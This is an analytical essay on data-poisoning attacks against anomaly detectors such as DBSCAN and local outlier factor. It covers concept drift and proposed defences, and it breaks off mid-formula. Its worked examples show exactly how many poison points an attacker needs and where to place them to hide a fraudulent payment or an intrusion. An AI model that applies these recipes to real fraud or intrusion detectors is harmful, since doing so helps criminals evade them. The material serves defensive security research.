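# Detecting data-poisoning attacks through concept drift, and the cost to anomaly-detector accuracy

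## Anomaly detectors that keep learning, and how poisoned data changes them

An anomaly detector is a model that learns from past data what normal data looks like and flags new points that do not fit. Banks use these models to find fraudulent payments, factories use them to find failing machines, and network operators use them to find intruders, a use that the computer scientist Dorothy Denning proposed in 1986. Most detectors learn from data that nobody has labeled as normal or anomalous.

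An anomaly detector learns what to accept from its training data, so anyone who can add to that data can change what it accepts, which is called data poisoning. The added points also shift the statistics of the data, so one possible defence is to monitor the data for change and treat a change as a sign of attack. Judging this defence requires understanding how detectors learn and how often data change without an attack.

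### A detector for one bank card

A simple detector might keep a cardholder's last 50 payments and flag any new payment that exceeds their mean by more than 60 euros. If the mean is 40 euros, the limit is 100 euros, so the detector accepts a 30-euro supermarket bill and flags a 900-euro television. Real systems use many more features (time, place, type of shop) and subtler measures of fit, such as how densely past data lie around the new point. Many still score how badly a point fits the past data and flag it if the score exceeds a threshold.

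The cardholder's habits change. She moves to a more expensive city or has a child, and a detector fitted to last year's payments starts to flag her ordinary shopping. So the operator retrains it or, as here, lets old payments drop out of the window as new ones arrive. *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (2010), a study of detectors that also measure distance from a running mean, treats regular retraining as necessary because most detectors work in environments that change. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, note that operators often retrain the detectors guarding industrial control systems because the monitored signals change as the plant runs.

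A detector can miss an anomaly, such as a fraudulent payment, or flag an honest payment, which is a false positive. The false positive rate is the share of normal points that the detector wrongly flags. In an invented example, a bank checks 100,000 honest payments and 100 fraudulent ones in a day. With a low threshold, its detector catches 90 of the frauds and flags 5% of the honest payments, or 5,000. When the bank raises the threshold, the false positive rate falls to 0.5%, or 500 payments, but the detector catches only 60 frauds. Whether 4,500 fewer false positives are worth 30 more missed frauds depends on how much a missed fraud and an annoyed customer each cost the bank.

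Accuracy is a poor measure here because a detector that never flags anything classifies about 99.9% of these payments correctly. False positives and false negatives both matter, and they matter most on clean data, since on most days nobody is attacking. The drawbacks of a defence therefore show up in clean-data performance, meaning how well the detector works when no attacker has touched its data. If a precaution against poisoning raises the false positive rate from 0.5% to 1%, the bank wrongly flags 500 more payments every day, whether or not there is an attack.

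### Poisoning, and what the attacker wants

Poisoning means adding or altering training data so that the trained model errs as the attacker wants. A patient thief with the card's details could do it to the detector above. He makes a payment of exactly 100 euros, which passes. It enters the window, pushes out an old payment of about 40, and lifts the mean by 60/50 = 1.20 euros, so the limit is now 101.20. His next payment is 101.20. If he carries on like this, with no honest payments in between, then after m payments the limit has risen by

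60 × (1.02^m − 1) euros.

Ten payments move it from 100 to about 113, and thirty-five move it to 160, without the detector flagging any of them. But the thief needs to control a large part of the training data to move it far. In a window of 50 points, ten poison points are a poison share of 20%, and thirty-five are 70%. Any claim about how much damage an attack does means little unless it also gives the poison share.

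An evasion attack alters the input at test time and leaves the training data alone, as when a thief splits one purchase of 900 euros into ten of 90. Vassilev and colleagues place poisoning at the training stage and evasion at deployment, so monitoring the training data won't detect an evasion attack that leaves those data unchanged. In a detector that keeps learning, though, the two can overlap. Each payment of 90 euros is a test input when it arrives and a training point a moment later, so a long enough run of evasions amounts to poisoning whether or not the thief intended it.

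Few poisoning attacks have been documented outside the laboratory, and Vassilev and colleagues say that poisoning is hard to mount in the real world because it requires some control over training. In the cases they list, attackers relied on operators continuously updating their systems on outside data, though none of these systems was an anomaly detector in the narrow sense. In 2016, Twitter users corrupted Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its conversations, in under 24 hours. At about the same time, attackers sent millions of emails to Gmail to try to retrain its spam filter. On VirusTotal, a service that pools malware samples, someone submitted many near-copies of one ransomware family until the service misclassified it.

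Poisoning attacks can be targeted or indiscriminate. A targeted attack makes the model err on particular points without changing its other behaviour; against an anomaly detector, it hides one chosen anomaly. An indiscriminate attack, as *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (2022) defines it, makes the model less useful overall. Early attackers of spam filters did this by sending spam filled with words from legitimate mail. The filter learned to associate those words with spam and began to block legitimate messages, and people switch off a filter that produces enough false positives.

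The survey *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (2022) draws the same distinction, using the terms "sample-specific" and "sample-generic". The distinction is somewhat less clear for anomaly detectors. Vassilev and colleagues describe an attack on an industrial plant in which the attacker imitates the signals of corrupted sensors while the detector is training, so that a real attack later goes unnoticed. They classify this as an attack that degrades the whole model, although its purpose is concealment. A detector that has learned to accept corrupted sensors can't do its main job, but it may still appear to work normally on every ordinary reading.

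This difference in breadth largely determines how visible an attack is. Indiscriminate poisoning usually makes standard performance figures collapse, while targeted poisoning barely changes them. A defender who monitors only the error rate is therefore likely to catch indiscriminate attacks but miss targeted ones. Vassilev and colleagues call targeted poisoning notoriously hard to defend against.

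What the attacker knows also matters. In a white-box attack, he knows the training data, the model, its settings and any defences. In a black-box attack, he knows little or nothing and can at most submit inputs and read the outputs. Gray-box attacks fall in between, for instance when he knows the type of model but not the data. White-box attackers are rare in practice, but they are a more informative test because a defence that survives one will also survive weaker attackers. Knowing less can make an attack much weaker. *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* reports that existing attacks that use only the training data are weak and often fail against deep neural networks.

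Attackers also differ in what they control. Vassilev and colleagues list six capabilities, including control of the model's parameters and of its source code, but the one that matters for a detector in service is control of some of the training data. Usually the attacker can only add data. A card thief, for example, cannot delete the cardholder's past payments. *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* adds two limits that fit how operators run such systems: the attacker controls at most a fixed fraction of the traffic, and the attack may raise the false positive rate only up to a fixed bound. Presumably an operator will investigate if the detector suddenly flags a tenth of all honest traffic, so a careful attacker has to keep it working well for everyone else.

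### Concept drift

We can describe the effect of poisoning by treating the data as draws from a probability distribution. Concept drift is a change over time in the joint distribution p(x, y), where x is a payment's features and y is its label, honest or fraudulent. Since p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y|x), drift can come from a change in either factor.

In virtual drift, p(x) changes, so the payments themselves look different. For example, the cardholder now spends 60 euros at a time, but every purchase is still honest. In real drift, p(y|x) changes, so the probability that a given payment is fraudulent changes. A 90-euro gift card was nearly always an honest purchase last year, but this year it often is not, because a fraud ring has started using gift cards. The two kinds of drift can occur together. An anomaly detector trained without labels models only p(x), so virtual drift is enough to make it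 inaccurate, and the name "virtual" is a little misleading.

Drift also varies in speed. In sudden drift the old distribution gives way to the new one at a single moment. In gradual drift the two alternate for a while, with the new one turning up more and more often. In incremental drift the data move from old to new through intermediate states. One formula for the incremental case, with D₀ as the old distribution, D₁ as the new one, and a transition from time t₁ to time t₂, is

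pₜ(x, y) = (1 − αₜ) · D₀(x, y) + αₜ · D₁(x, y), where αₜ = (t − t₁) / (t₂ − t₁).

The weight αₜ climbs from 0 to 1, and halfway through the transition old and new count equally.

The terminology is not settled, however. Read literally, the formula describes a stream in which each point comes from the new distribution with probability αₜ. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues, 2026) uses that rule to simulate *gradual* drift, and keeps "incremental" for a single distribution that evolves continuously. The survey *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (2023) makes the same distinction. Two experiments on "incremental" drift may therefore disagree because they simulated different kinds of drift.

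Poisoned training data have the same mathematical form. If the poison share is ε and the poison points follow a distribution Q, the training data follow (1 − ε) · D₀ + ε · Q, and their mean shifts by ε times the difference between the means of Q and D₀. The thief's first ten payments average about 106 euros, against 40 for the honest ones, so a poison share of 20% moves the mean by 0.2 × 66, or about 13 euros, which agrees with the earlier count. To move the mean far, he needs either many points or extreme ones, which the detector flags. The shift in the mean might reveal the attack even though no single payment does. Drift that an attacker causes in this way is called adversarial drift, as opposed to ordinary drift in the source of the data.

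### How a drift detector works

A drift detector compares new data, or the model's errors on them, with those from an earlier reference window. It signals a change when a statistic measuring the difference exceeds a threshold.

For the bank card, suppose the reference is a run of older payments with a mean of 40 euros and a standard deviation of 20. The mean of 50 new payments will vary by chance, with a standard deviation of about 20/√50 = 2.8 euros. An alarm set at three times that, a rise of roughly 8.5 euros, should catch the thief after ten payments, when the mean has risen by 13 euros, but will probably miss him if he stops after five, when it has risen by 6. *DenDrift* (2021), a method for profiling the behaviour of computers on a network, also looks for changes in the mean of the data. Its data, from the security company F-Secure, had no labels, so it could not detect a change in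 p(y|x).

Where labels exist, the detector can monitor errors instead. The Drift Detection Method (DDM, 2004) is among the simplest such methods. It tracks the error rate e over the n points so far and its standard deviation s = √(e(1 − e)/n), and stores their values, e_min and s_min, from the point where e + s was lowest. DDM issues a warning when e + s reaches e_min + 2s_min and signals drift when it reaches e_min + 3s_min, at which point the operator replaces the model.

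Suppose the error rate was 5% over the first 1,000 payments, which gives s = 0.69%. The warning level is then 6.4% and the drift level 7.1%. If the error rate on new payments doubles to 10%, the running average rises gradually, and DDM signals drift after about 400 more payments. An operator who acted on the warning level would respond after about 160, but chance triggers warnings more often than drift signals. Shortening the detection delay, which is the wait between the change and the signal, generally causes more false alarms, much as lowering the anomaly detector's threshold causes more false positives. From here on, "false positive rate" refers only to the anomaly detector, and "false-alarm rate" means how often a poisoning alarm sounds when there is no attack.

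Cerqueira and colleagues tested 14 drift detectors on seven real datasets into which they had injected known drifts. They tuned each detector beforehand on the datasets it would not be tested on, and counted an alarm as correct if it fell between the start of the drift and a set delay after its end. On gradual drift, DDM had an average recall of 0.69 to 0.89, depending on the type of change, but its precision was only 0.04 to 0.08, so more than nine alarms in ten were false. SEED, which compares older and newer stretches of the stream and was one of the best detectors in the benchmark, had a precision of 0.09 to 0.33 and a recall of 0.19 to 0.87 on the same drifts.

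These figures depend on the experiment's design. Each simulated stream contained only one drift, which left long stretches in which any alarm was false. Every detector's precision would look better on a stream with more drifts. But the experimenters also helped the detectors by giving them the true label of every point immediately. A bank may wait weeks for a customer to dispute a payment, and an anomaly detector that works without labels never receives them. *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* concludes that methods based on a model's errors are in general unsuitable for this kind of monitoring.

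Monitoring only p(x), the distribution of the features, requires no labels but misses changes that affect only the labels. ABCD(X), a method in the benchmark that works this way, detected sudden reshufflings of the features almost perfectly, with an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of 0.98. When Cerqueira and colleagues swapped the labels of one class and left the features unchanged, its F1 score was 0.

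A drift detector succeeds when it correctly finds any real change, but a poisoning alarm must also distinguish attacks from legitimate changes. Suppose the monitor on the bank card promptly and correctly detects that the cardholder's mean payment has risen from 40 euros to 53. The alarm is right if a thief caused the rise, but the same data would produce a false alarm if the cardholder had moved to a more expensive city. Better statistics on the mean would not prevent that false alarm, because the mean did change. Researchers on data streams have since classified adversarial drift into types, but a patient attacker can choose the type that looks most like an ordinary change.

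The operator still has to decide how to respond to a drift alarm. Refusing the new payments keeps a thief out, but if the cardholder has moved, it also leaves the detector fitted to their old city. Poisoning causes drift, but so do most ordinary changes in people, machines and networks. A doctoral dissertation at Purdue University raised the question of how much accuracy an anomaly detector loses in ordinary use when its operator treats drift as a warning of attack.

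## A density-based detector: catching the attack by perturbing data points

Bhargava's (2019) Purdue dissertation, *Adversarial Anomaly Detection*, concerns targeted poisoning. In one example, a thief with a stolen card plans a single large purchase. Spending less to get past the detector would defeat his purpose, so he poisons the training data until the detector accepts the full amount. Bhargava calls the resulting shift concept drift and tries to use it to recognise attacks on three kinds of detector. Bhargava concludes that a defender can recognise the attacks, but that the detector then does its ordinary job less well. The first detector is DBSCAN.

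Bhargava's attacker always knows the operator's algorithm and its settings. With "limited knowledge" he also knows the distribution of the training data. With "perfect knowledge" he knows every training point, perhaps from eavesdropping on the network traffic used for training. He can add points anywhere, but he can't change the anomaly he wants to hide, and the defender doesn't know which anomaly that is. He wants to add as few points as possible, and Bhargava measures a detector's robustness by the smallest number the attacker needs. Bhargava lists having only one attacker among the model's limits, since several working together might need less effort.

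### How DBSCAN separates normal points from anomalies

DBSCAN, a clustering algorithm that Martin Ester and colleagues published in 1996, groups points that lie close together and leaves out isolated ones. It serves as an anomaly detector if the operator treats the left-out points as anomalies. It has two settings, a radius ε and a minimum count α. A point is a *core point* if at least α points, itself included, lie within ε of it. Two core points belong to the same cluster if they lie within ε of each other or are linked by a chain of core points in which each step is at most ε. A *border point* is not a core point but lies within ε of one, and it joins that core point's cluster. Points that are neither core points nor border points are anomalies.

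Suppose a cardholder has made payments of 30, 32, 35, 36, 39, 43 and 60 euros, and the bank sets ε to 5 euros and α to 4. The payments of 32, 35, 36 and 39 euros are core points, and those of 30 and 43 euros are border points. The 60-euro payment has no neighbours, so DBSCAN flags it.

A thief who wants the 60-euro payment accepted adds six payments of 45, 47, 49, 51, 53 and 55 euros. Each has at least four payments within 5 euros of it, so all six are core points, and the 43-euro payment becomes one too. The cluster now runs from 30 to 55 euros. The 60-euro payment is within 5 euros of the 55-euro payment, so it joins the cluster as a border point, even though the thief has not altered it.

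The attack works because DBSCAN lets a cluster take any shape. This is useful because groups of normal behaviour are rarely round, but it also means that a narrow strip of points counts as part of the cluster just as much as the broad middle does.

### How many poison points the attack needs

In Bhargava's version of the attack, the attacker finds the cluster point nearest to his anomaly and lays poison points along the straight line between the two. The neighbourhood of a core point on this line covers a length of 2ε and has to hold α points. So he needs roughly α points for every 2ε of distance. If d is the distance from the anomaly to the cluster, the estimate is

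α × ⌈d / (2ε)⌉ poison points,

where the brackets mean rounding up. In the payment example this gives 4 × ⌈17/10⌉ = 8, and the thief managed with six.

For three of the network attacks in the experiments, Bhargava set α to 30 and ε to 0.4. If an anomaly lies 1.6 from the cluster, then d/(2ε) is 2 and the attacker needs 60 poisoned points. The training set in those experiments had 700 normal points, so the attack would enlarge it by 8.6%, and 7.9% of the resulting 760 points would be poisoned.

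The definition of a core point seems to allow an attack that uses fewer points than this strategy, which Bhargava presents as optimal for an attacker who knows only the distribution of the data. At the same distance of 1.6, the attacker can put 29 identical points at 0.8 and one point each at 0.4 and 1.2. All three positions then have at least 30 points within 0.4, so every added point is a core point. Each step is exactly 0.4, so the anomaly joins the cluster. This takes 31 points instead of 60. It assumes that the nearest cluster point is itself a core point, but Bhargava's proof assumes that too. His estimate is probably better read as a sufficient number of points than as the minimum, and a defender who treats it as the minimum will overestimate how safe he is.

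An attacker with perfect knowledge can also use normal points that already lie in the gap, and so add fewer of their own. Bhargava therefore subtracts from the estimate the number of normal points expected between 2σ + ε and 2σ + d from the cluster's centre, assuming that normal points' distances from the centre follow a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation σ. If σ were 0.8, that range would run from 2.5σ to 4σ and hold about 0.6% of the data, or four points in 700, so the attacker would need 56 points instead of 60. In data with many features, most of those four points would not lie in the direction of the attack, so the real reduction may be smaller.

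The main formula does not include the size of the training set. Sixty points are 8.6% of a training set of 700, but with the same settings they would be less than 0.1% of one with 70,000. An operator with more data would probably also raise α, which makes the attack harder. Still, we can infer little about a larger system from the poison share that succeeds against 700 points unless we also know how the larger system's operator chose α and ε.

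Before Bhargava, Crussell and Kegelmeyer (2015) attacked DBSCAN with a strip of added points in *Attacking DBSCAN for Fun and Profit*. Their target was AnDarwin, a tool that uses DBSCAN to find plagiarised Android apps among 265,000 from 17 markets. Apps in the same cluster are probably copies of one another, so a cluster with more than one author suggests plagiarism. The two researchers could merge clusters of unrelated apps by inserting crafted apps, which they call "data mines". They describe an attacker with an indiscriminate aim, who wants the analyst to lose confidence in the tool and abandon it, or to waste time on false accusations.

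The number of points needed follows a similar pattern in their attack. AnDarwin measures the similarity of two apps by dividing the number of features they share by the number that at least one of them has. If apps must reach a similarity of T to count as neighbours, and the minimum count is 2, an attacker needs at most

(1 + T) / (1 − T) − 1

crafted apps to connect two clusters of apps of similar size. That is two apps for T = 0.5 and eight for T = 0.8. For a minimum count of 5, Crussell and Kegelmeyer, in *Attacking DBSCAN for Fun and Profit, Supplementary Material*, replace T with its square root, which raises the eight to 17. They also allow for the case in which the points at the two ends are not core points. This can add up to twice the minimum count, a cost that Bhargava's estimate leaves out.

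### What the attack did to real datasets

Bhargava tested the attack on nine types of anomaly from five datasets. Five types came from KDD Cup '99, an old collection of network connections. These were three denial-of-service attacks (back, neptune and teardrop) and two network scans (nmap and ipsweep). The other four were a denial-of-service attack from the newer intrusion dataset CICIDS2017, fraudulent card payments, change points in time series from Yahoo, and anomalies in a thyroid dataset. The minimum count was always 30, and the radius ranged from 0.12 to 0.8. For the KDD and Yahoo data, Bhargava drew 700 normal points at random and averaged the results over ten anomalies of each type. DBSCAN flagged all these anomalies before the attack.

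On average, the attacker had to control about 6% of the training set, or 42 points in 700. Controlling about 5% raised his chance of evading the detector from 0 to 80%. The perfect-knowledge estimate was close to the measured numbers, while the simpler formula gave higher ones. By comparison, the card thief who held 20% of a 50-payment window had moved the bank's limit only from 100 euros to 113. An attacker can do far more with each poison point when he needs to hide only one point and knows where the cluster ends.

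The attack usually lowered the false positive rate, which Bhargava calls counterintuitive. On the nmap data, the rate fell from 1.7% to 0.3%, or from about twelve normal points in 700 to two. This is probably because some normal points lie just outside the cluster, and the attacker takes in some of them when he extends the cluster toward his anomaly. The rate did not change on the Thyroid and CICIDS2017 data, and it did not rise on any of the nine datasets.

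An operator who monitors false positives therefore has no reason to investigate. Bhargava infers that density-based detectors resist indiscriminate attacks better than targeted ones, because the added points make DBSCAN accept more. That inference seems too broad, because the poison in these experiments was meant to hide an anomaly, and the results are weak evidence of how well DBSCAN resists an attacker who wants false positives. Crussell and Kegelmeyer's attack did make AnDarwin, a DBSCAN-based tool, much less useful overall, although in that case the merged clusters themselves produced the false accusations.

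### The defence: shifting the points slightly

A defender could try to make the attacker use more points to build the strip by shrinking the radius. If ε falls from 0.4 to 0.2, the estimate for an anomaly 1.6 away doubles from 60 points to 120. But every normal point then needs 30 neighbours, or at least one core point, within half the distance. Halving the radius cuts the neighbourhood to a quarter of its area with two features, and to about a thousandth of its volume with ten. Many normal points at the thinner edges of the cluster would drop out, and gaps would open up inside the data too. Bhargava rejects this defence because the extra false positives would make the system useless, though the dissertation gives no measurements of them.

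Crussell and Kegelmeyer reached a similar conclusion about AnDarwin. Raising the similarity threshold or the minimum count forces the attacker to craft more apps, but the analyst then misses real plagiarism. This happens because AnDarwin's suspects are inside the clusters, whereas an anomaly detector's suspects are outside them.

Bhargava instead proposes keeping the radius fixed and shifting data points by random amounts much smaller than the radius. A normal point in a broad, dense region has core points on every side, so a small shift leaves it within the radius of many of them. The hidden anomaly is connected to the cluster only by a narrow strip of poison points. If it moves slightly away from the end of the strip, it is no longer within the radius of any core point, and the detector labels it an anomaly again.

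Suppose the last core point of the strip lies exactly 0.4 from the anomaly, the maximum distance that counts as in range. With two features, a shift of 0.05 in a random direction takes the anomaly out of range about 52% of the time. A normal point with a dozen core points within 0.3 stays within range of all of them after moving 0.05. But some normal points at the edge of the cluster also depend on one or two distant core points, so the same shift can push them out of the cluster and produce false positives.

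The method depends on the attacker using few poison points. Bhargava argues that surrounding the anomaly evenly with poison would take more points and create a new cluster, which is easy to notice. It would take more points, but it would create a new cluster only if the surrounding points stay separate from the strip. DBSCAN merges them into the old cluster as soon as a chain of core points connects them.

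Rounding in the formula can also give the attacker a margin without extra points. An anomaly 1.3 from the cluster requires the same 60 points as one 1.6 away, and with those 60 he can place his last core point only 0.1 from the anomaly. Shifting the anomaly by 0.05 then has no effect. Shifting every point might still break the strip somewhere else, but an attacker who knows about the defence can presumably widen the margin by adding a few more points. Bhargava's experiments did not include such an attacker.

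### The cost in false positives

The table below gives the false positive rates that Bhargava reports. The dissertation reports a rate "after the attack" twice, once with the attack results and once with the defence results. The table includes both because they often differ.

| Anomaly type | Before the attack | After the attack (attack results) | After the attack (defence results) | With the defence | Perturbation |
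|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KDD: back | 2.4% | 1.4% | 2.4% | 3.2% | 0.10 |
| KDD: neptune | 2.4% | 1.6% | 2.4% | 3.2% | 0.05 |
| KDD: teardrop | 2.4% | 1.3% | 2.4% | 6.8% | 0.03 |
| KDD: nmap | 1.7% | 0.3% | 0.17% | 2.7% | 0.10 |
| KDD: ipsweep | 1.7% | 0.4% | 1.7% | 3.0% | 0.10 |
| Yahoo S5 | 1.0% | 0.7% | 0.7% | 1.7% | 0.13 |
| Thyroid | 4.0% | 4.0% | 4.0% | 4.0% | 0.10 |
| Credit card | 1.6% | 1.3% | 1.3% | 2.1% | 0.10 |
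| CICIDS2017 | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 5.0% | 0.30 |

The increase was largest on CICIDS2017, where the detector wrongly flagged 4 of every 1,000 normal connections without the defence and 50 with it. On teardrop, the figure rose from 24 per 1,000 before the attack to 68. On Thyroid, the defence did not raise the rate. The median increase over the pre-attack rate was 0.8 percentage points, so the rise would have been moderate for most operators and severe for two of the nine.

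The two sets of "after the attack" figures can't both be right. The figure printed beside the defence results matches the rate before the attack for back, neptune, teardrop and ipsweep, but the rate after the attack for Yahoo and the credit cards. The nmap figure of 0.17% matches neither and looks like a misprint for 1.7%, the rate before the attack.

The defence raised the average rate over the nine rows to 3.5%, from 2.0% before the attack or 1.3% after it. The rate before the attack is the more useful baseline for an operator, because the lower rate afterwards is a side effect of a cluster that has grown too large. On either baseline, the defence raised the rate in eight of the nine rows.

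Some of these changes are small. In a sample of 700 points, a rate of 2.4% means 17 false positives and 3.2% means 22, so back and neptune add only five or six. At a rate of 2.4%, the standard deviation from random sampling is about 0.6 percentage points, so a different sample could easily have started at 3%. The rise to 6.8% on teardrop, or 48 false positives, is too large to dismiss in this way. Bhargava counts any training point that DBSCAN leaves outside the cluster as a false positive, so these rates describe the training data and may not hold for later traffic.

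The perturbation ranged from 0.03 on teardrop to 0.3 on CICIDS2017. Bhargava gives the average as 11%, but it is unclear what this is a percentage of. If the numbers are distances, 0.3 is not small relative to the radius of 0.5 on CICIDS2017. Larger perturbations did not consistently lead to larger increases in false positives, since teardrop had the smallest perturbation and one of the largest increases.

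It's also unclear how much a defender should perturb the points. Bhargava describes 11% as the average perturbation needed to classify the anomalous points as outliers, which suggests that the amounts were large enough to expose points the experimenter already knew were anomalous. A defender using the detector in practice doesn't know which point the attacker is hiding, or whether there is one. If he sets the perturbation too low, he misses the attack, and if he sets it high to be safe, he presumably gets more false positives than these rates suggest.

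Without a detection rate for each perturbation, we can't say how much detection improves for a given increase in false positives. Bhargava reports that the defences for the three detectors together caught 83% of attacks on average, provided the attacker used the optimal strategy, but gives no separate rate for DBSCAN. The defence also lengthens the list of flagged points without separately signalling that an attack is under way. On teardrop, the operator would have had to check 48 wrongly flagged normal points to find one hidden anomaly.

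The main gap is that Bhargava measured the defence's effect on accuracy only on poisoned data. The dissertation compares the false positive rate after the attack with the rate after the defence has exposed it, but does not run the defence on clean data. Performance on clean data might be somewhat worse than the table suggests, because the strip in the poisoned data keeps some stragglers inside the cluster that would otherwise fall outside it, and clean data has no strip. Testing on clean data would also have given the false-alarm rate, by showing how many points drop out when there is no attack.

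Other researchers have reported defences with little apparent loss of accuracy. Crussell and Kegelmeyer trained a classifier to recognise and remove injected apps, using measures of how unusual each point is. Trained on as few as five simulated merges, it restored AnDarwin's accuracy almost completely. But they used the same rule for choosing which clusters to merge in both training and testing. They describe using different rules as more realistic, and leave it to future work. When they used another rule for both, recovery was less stable if the attacker had merged many clusters.

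*Defending OC SVM based IDS from poisoning attacks* uses DBSCAN itself as the defence, to filter poison out of the training data for a one-class support vector machine, a detector that learns a boundary around normal points. The attack had cut the detector's accuracy to 0.5 in most settings, and after filtering, accuracy was very close to its original value or higher. So removing poison need not make a detector worse. However, this attack is far less subtle than Bhargava's, and points that have such a large effect are probably easier to filter out. Accuracy can also stay the same while false positives rise, if the detector misses fewer anomalies. And an attacker who knew about the filter could try to connect the poison to the normal cluster with a strip of extra points, as Bhargava's attacker does.

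### A test of shape, with no comparison over time

To run the defence, the operator takes a single dataset, shifts its points, and observes which of them leave the cluster. Bhargava describes this as based on the concept drift that poison causes, but it is not a drift detector in the sense used so far, because it has no reference window and doesn't compare new data with old. It responds to a narrow strip in the data regardless of when the strip appeared, and would give the same result if the points had arrived in a different order.

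Because it tests local shape, the detector might not flag some of the ordinary drift that sets off other methods. Once the cardholder who moved to a more expensive city has made enough payments there, those payments form a broad, dense region of their own, and shifting them slightly should have little effect.

Bhargava's experiments can't confirm this because the datasets were fixed samples in which normal behaviour did not change. The Yahoo data come closest, since the anomalies there were change points in time series. But Bhargava used those change points as the attacker's anomaly, so the defence counted as successful when it flagged them. In another application, the same change might be a legitimate one that the detector ought to learn.

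Gradual change could cause more trouble. If a company moves its computers to new software over several months, a few machines may show behaviour halfway between the old and the new. Their data may form a thin chain between two dense regions, much like the strip an attacker builds. Shifting the points would push some of these machines out of the cluster, and the operator would have to work out whether the cause was an attack or a half-finished upgrade.

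## Two further detectors: local outlier factor and one-class support vector machine

DBSCAN applies one radius to the whole dataset, which works poorly when some groups of normal points are tight and others loose. Bhargava also tested two detectors that define normal differently, the local outlier factor and the one-class support vector machine, on the same nine types of anomaly. The attacker needed far fewer poison points against each of them than the 42 needed against DBSCAN.

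### Comparing a point's density with its neighbours'

In *LOF*, Breunig, Kriegel and colleagues (2000) describe a dataset with 400 points in a loose cluster, 100 in a tight one, and a stray point just outside the tight cluster. The stray point is closer to the tight cluster than the members of the loose cluster are to one another. Any distance limit strict enough to flag it would therefore flag the loose cluster too. To solve this, their local outlier factor (LOF) compares the density around a point with the density around its neighbours.

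For a point p, the operator finds the k nearest neighbours and takes a distance to each. The distance to a neighbour o is either the actual distance from p to o or the distance from o to its own k-th nearest neighbour, whichever is larger. This rule smooths out chance differences between points that lie very close together. The local density of p is 1 divided by the average of these distances, and

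LOF(p) = (average local density of p's neighbours) / (local density of p).

A value near 1 means p is about as crowded as its neighbours, and a much larger value means it is isolated. Breunig and colleagues prove that points deep inside an evenly spaced cluster score close to 1. If the largest distance in the cluster, measured this way, is 20% greater than the smallest, those points score between 0.83 and 1.2.

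Suppose a cardholder has made payments of 30, 32, 34, 36, 38 and 60 euros, and the bank sets k to 2. The nearest neighbours of the 60-euro payment are the 38-euro and 36-euro payments, at an average reachability distance of 23 euros. Each of those two payments has an average reachability distance of 3 euros to its own neighbours. The 60-euro payment therefore has an LOF of (1/3)/(1/23), or about 7.7, while the 38-euro payment has an LOF of 1.25.

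A thief who wants the 60-euro payment accepted could add a payment of 50 euros. The LOF falls to 3.3, because one of the two neighbours is now also isolated. If he instead adds payments of 58 and 59 euros, it falls to 0.9, and the 60-euro payment looks normal. He only has to give his payment neighbours that are about as crowded as it is, whereas the thief who attacked DBSCAN had to build a chain to the honest payments.

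So k poison points around the anomaly should be enough, however far it lies from the normal data. Bhargava set k to 20 and tested whether fewer would work. An attacker with perfect knowledge adds points one at a time near the anomaly, but far enough from the cluster that the cluster's density doesn't rise, and stops when the anomaly's LOF drops below 1. An attacker with limited knowledge estimates how many normal points already lie near the anomaly and subtracts that number from 20.

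On average the attacker needed 7.6 points. The dissertation gives this as 1.4% of the training data, although 7.6 points in 700 is 1.1%. The attack probably needs even fewer points. The measured false positive rates were between 2% and 11%, which suggests that the detector's threshold was well above 1, since many ordinary points in a cluster score slightly more than 1. An attacker who knew the threshold could stop adding points as soon as his score fell below it.

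As with DBSCAN, the attack made the detector look slightly better. The false positive rate fell for seven of the nine anomaly types, and the average went from 3.8% to 2.7%.

### Swapping a few neighbours

Bhargava's defence for LOF tests how strongly a point's score depends on a few of its neighbours. It has four steps:

1. The operator collects the points that the detector accepted but that scored close to the threshold. An attacker who wants to save effort will stop as soon as his anomaly passes, so the anomaly should be among them. In the experiments, this group held about 3% of the data, or 21 points in 700.
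2. For each of these points, the operator replaces 3 of the 20 neighbours, chosen at random, with the next nearest points outside the neighbourhood.
3. He recalculates the LOF and divides the change by the old value. The result is the point's sensitivity.
4. He ranks the points by sensitivity and investigates the most sensitive ones. The number he investigates is the number of poison points that the limited-knowledge estimate predicts.

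In the payment example, replacing the 58-euro poison payment with the next nearest payment, 38 euros, raises the LOF of the 60-euro payment from 0.9 to 4.8. A similar swap for the honest 34-euro payment raises its LOF only from 0.7 to 1.0, because the replacement comes from the same dense group.

The defence found all ten hidden anomalies in both nmap and Thyroid, nine each in Yahoo and the credit card data, eight in ipsweep, seven in back, five each in neptune and teardrop, and only two in CICIDS2017. That is 65 out of 90, or 72%, although the dissertation reports an average of 80%.

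Part of this success would have come from luck. An operator who investigated eight points, close to the average size of the attack, from a group of 21 that included the anomaly would find it 38% of the time by picking at random. The sensitivity score seems to roughly double that rate on average, but it did worse than random picking on CICIDS2017.

Bhargava reports no false positive rate for this defence, so its effect on accuracy is unmeasured, but the procedure gives some idea of it. The operator always investigates a fixed number of points, and even the lowest sensitivity gives him some to investigate. On clean data, eight investigated points would nearly all be normal, which would add about 1.1 percentage points to the false positive rate. The list of points also can't serve as a poisoning alarm, because it is just as long when there is no attack.

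Bhargava argues that an attacker would need many more points to defeat the defence. The attacker could surround the anomaly with 23 poison points, so that the three replacements are also poison and the swap changes little. That is three times as many points as the average attack uses, but only about half as many as the attacker needed against DBSCAN.

### A boundary around most of the data

A one-class support vector machine (SVM) learns a boundary directly, without using local density. In *Support Vector Method for Novelty Detection*, Schölkopf, Williamson and colleagues (1999) sought a simple region that a new point would fall outside with a preset probability, ν.

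The detector uses a kernel, a function that measures how similar two points are and implicitly places each point x in a new space, at a position Φ(x). In that space, training finds a plane that separates most of the data from the origin and lies as far from the origin as possible. The score of a point is

g(x) = w · Φ(x) − ρ,

where w sets the direction of the plane and ρ its offset. The detector accepts points with a positive score and flags those with a negative one. With a Gaussian kernel, in which similarity fades smoothly with distance, the plane corresponds to a curved boundary around the original data.

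For n training points, the detector chooses w and ρ to minimise

½‖w‖² + (1/(νn)) · Σ ξᵢ − ρ,

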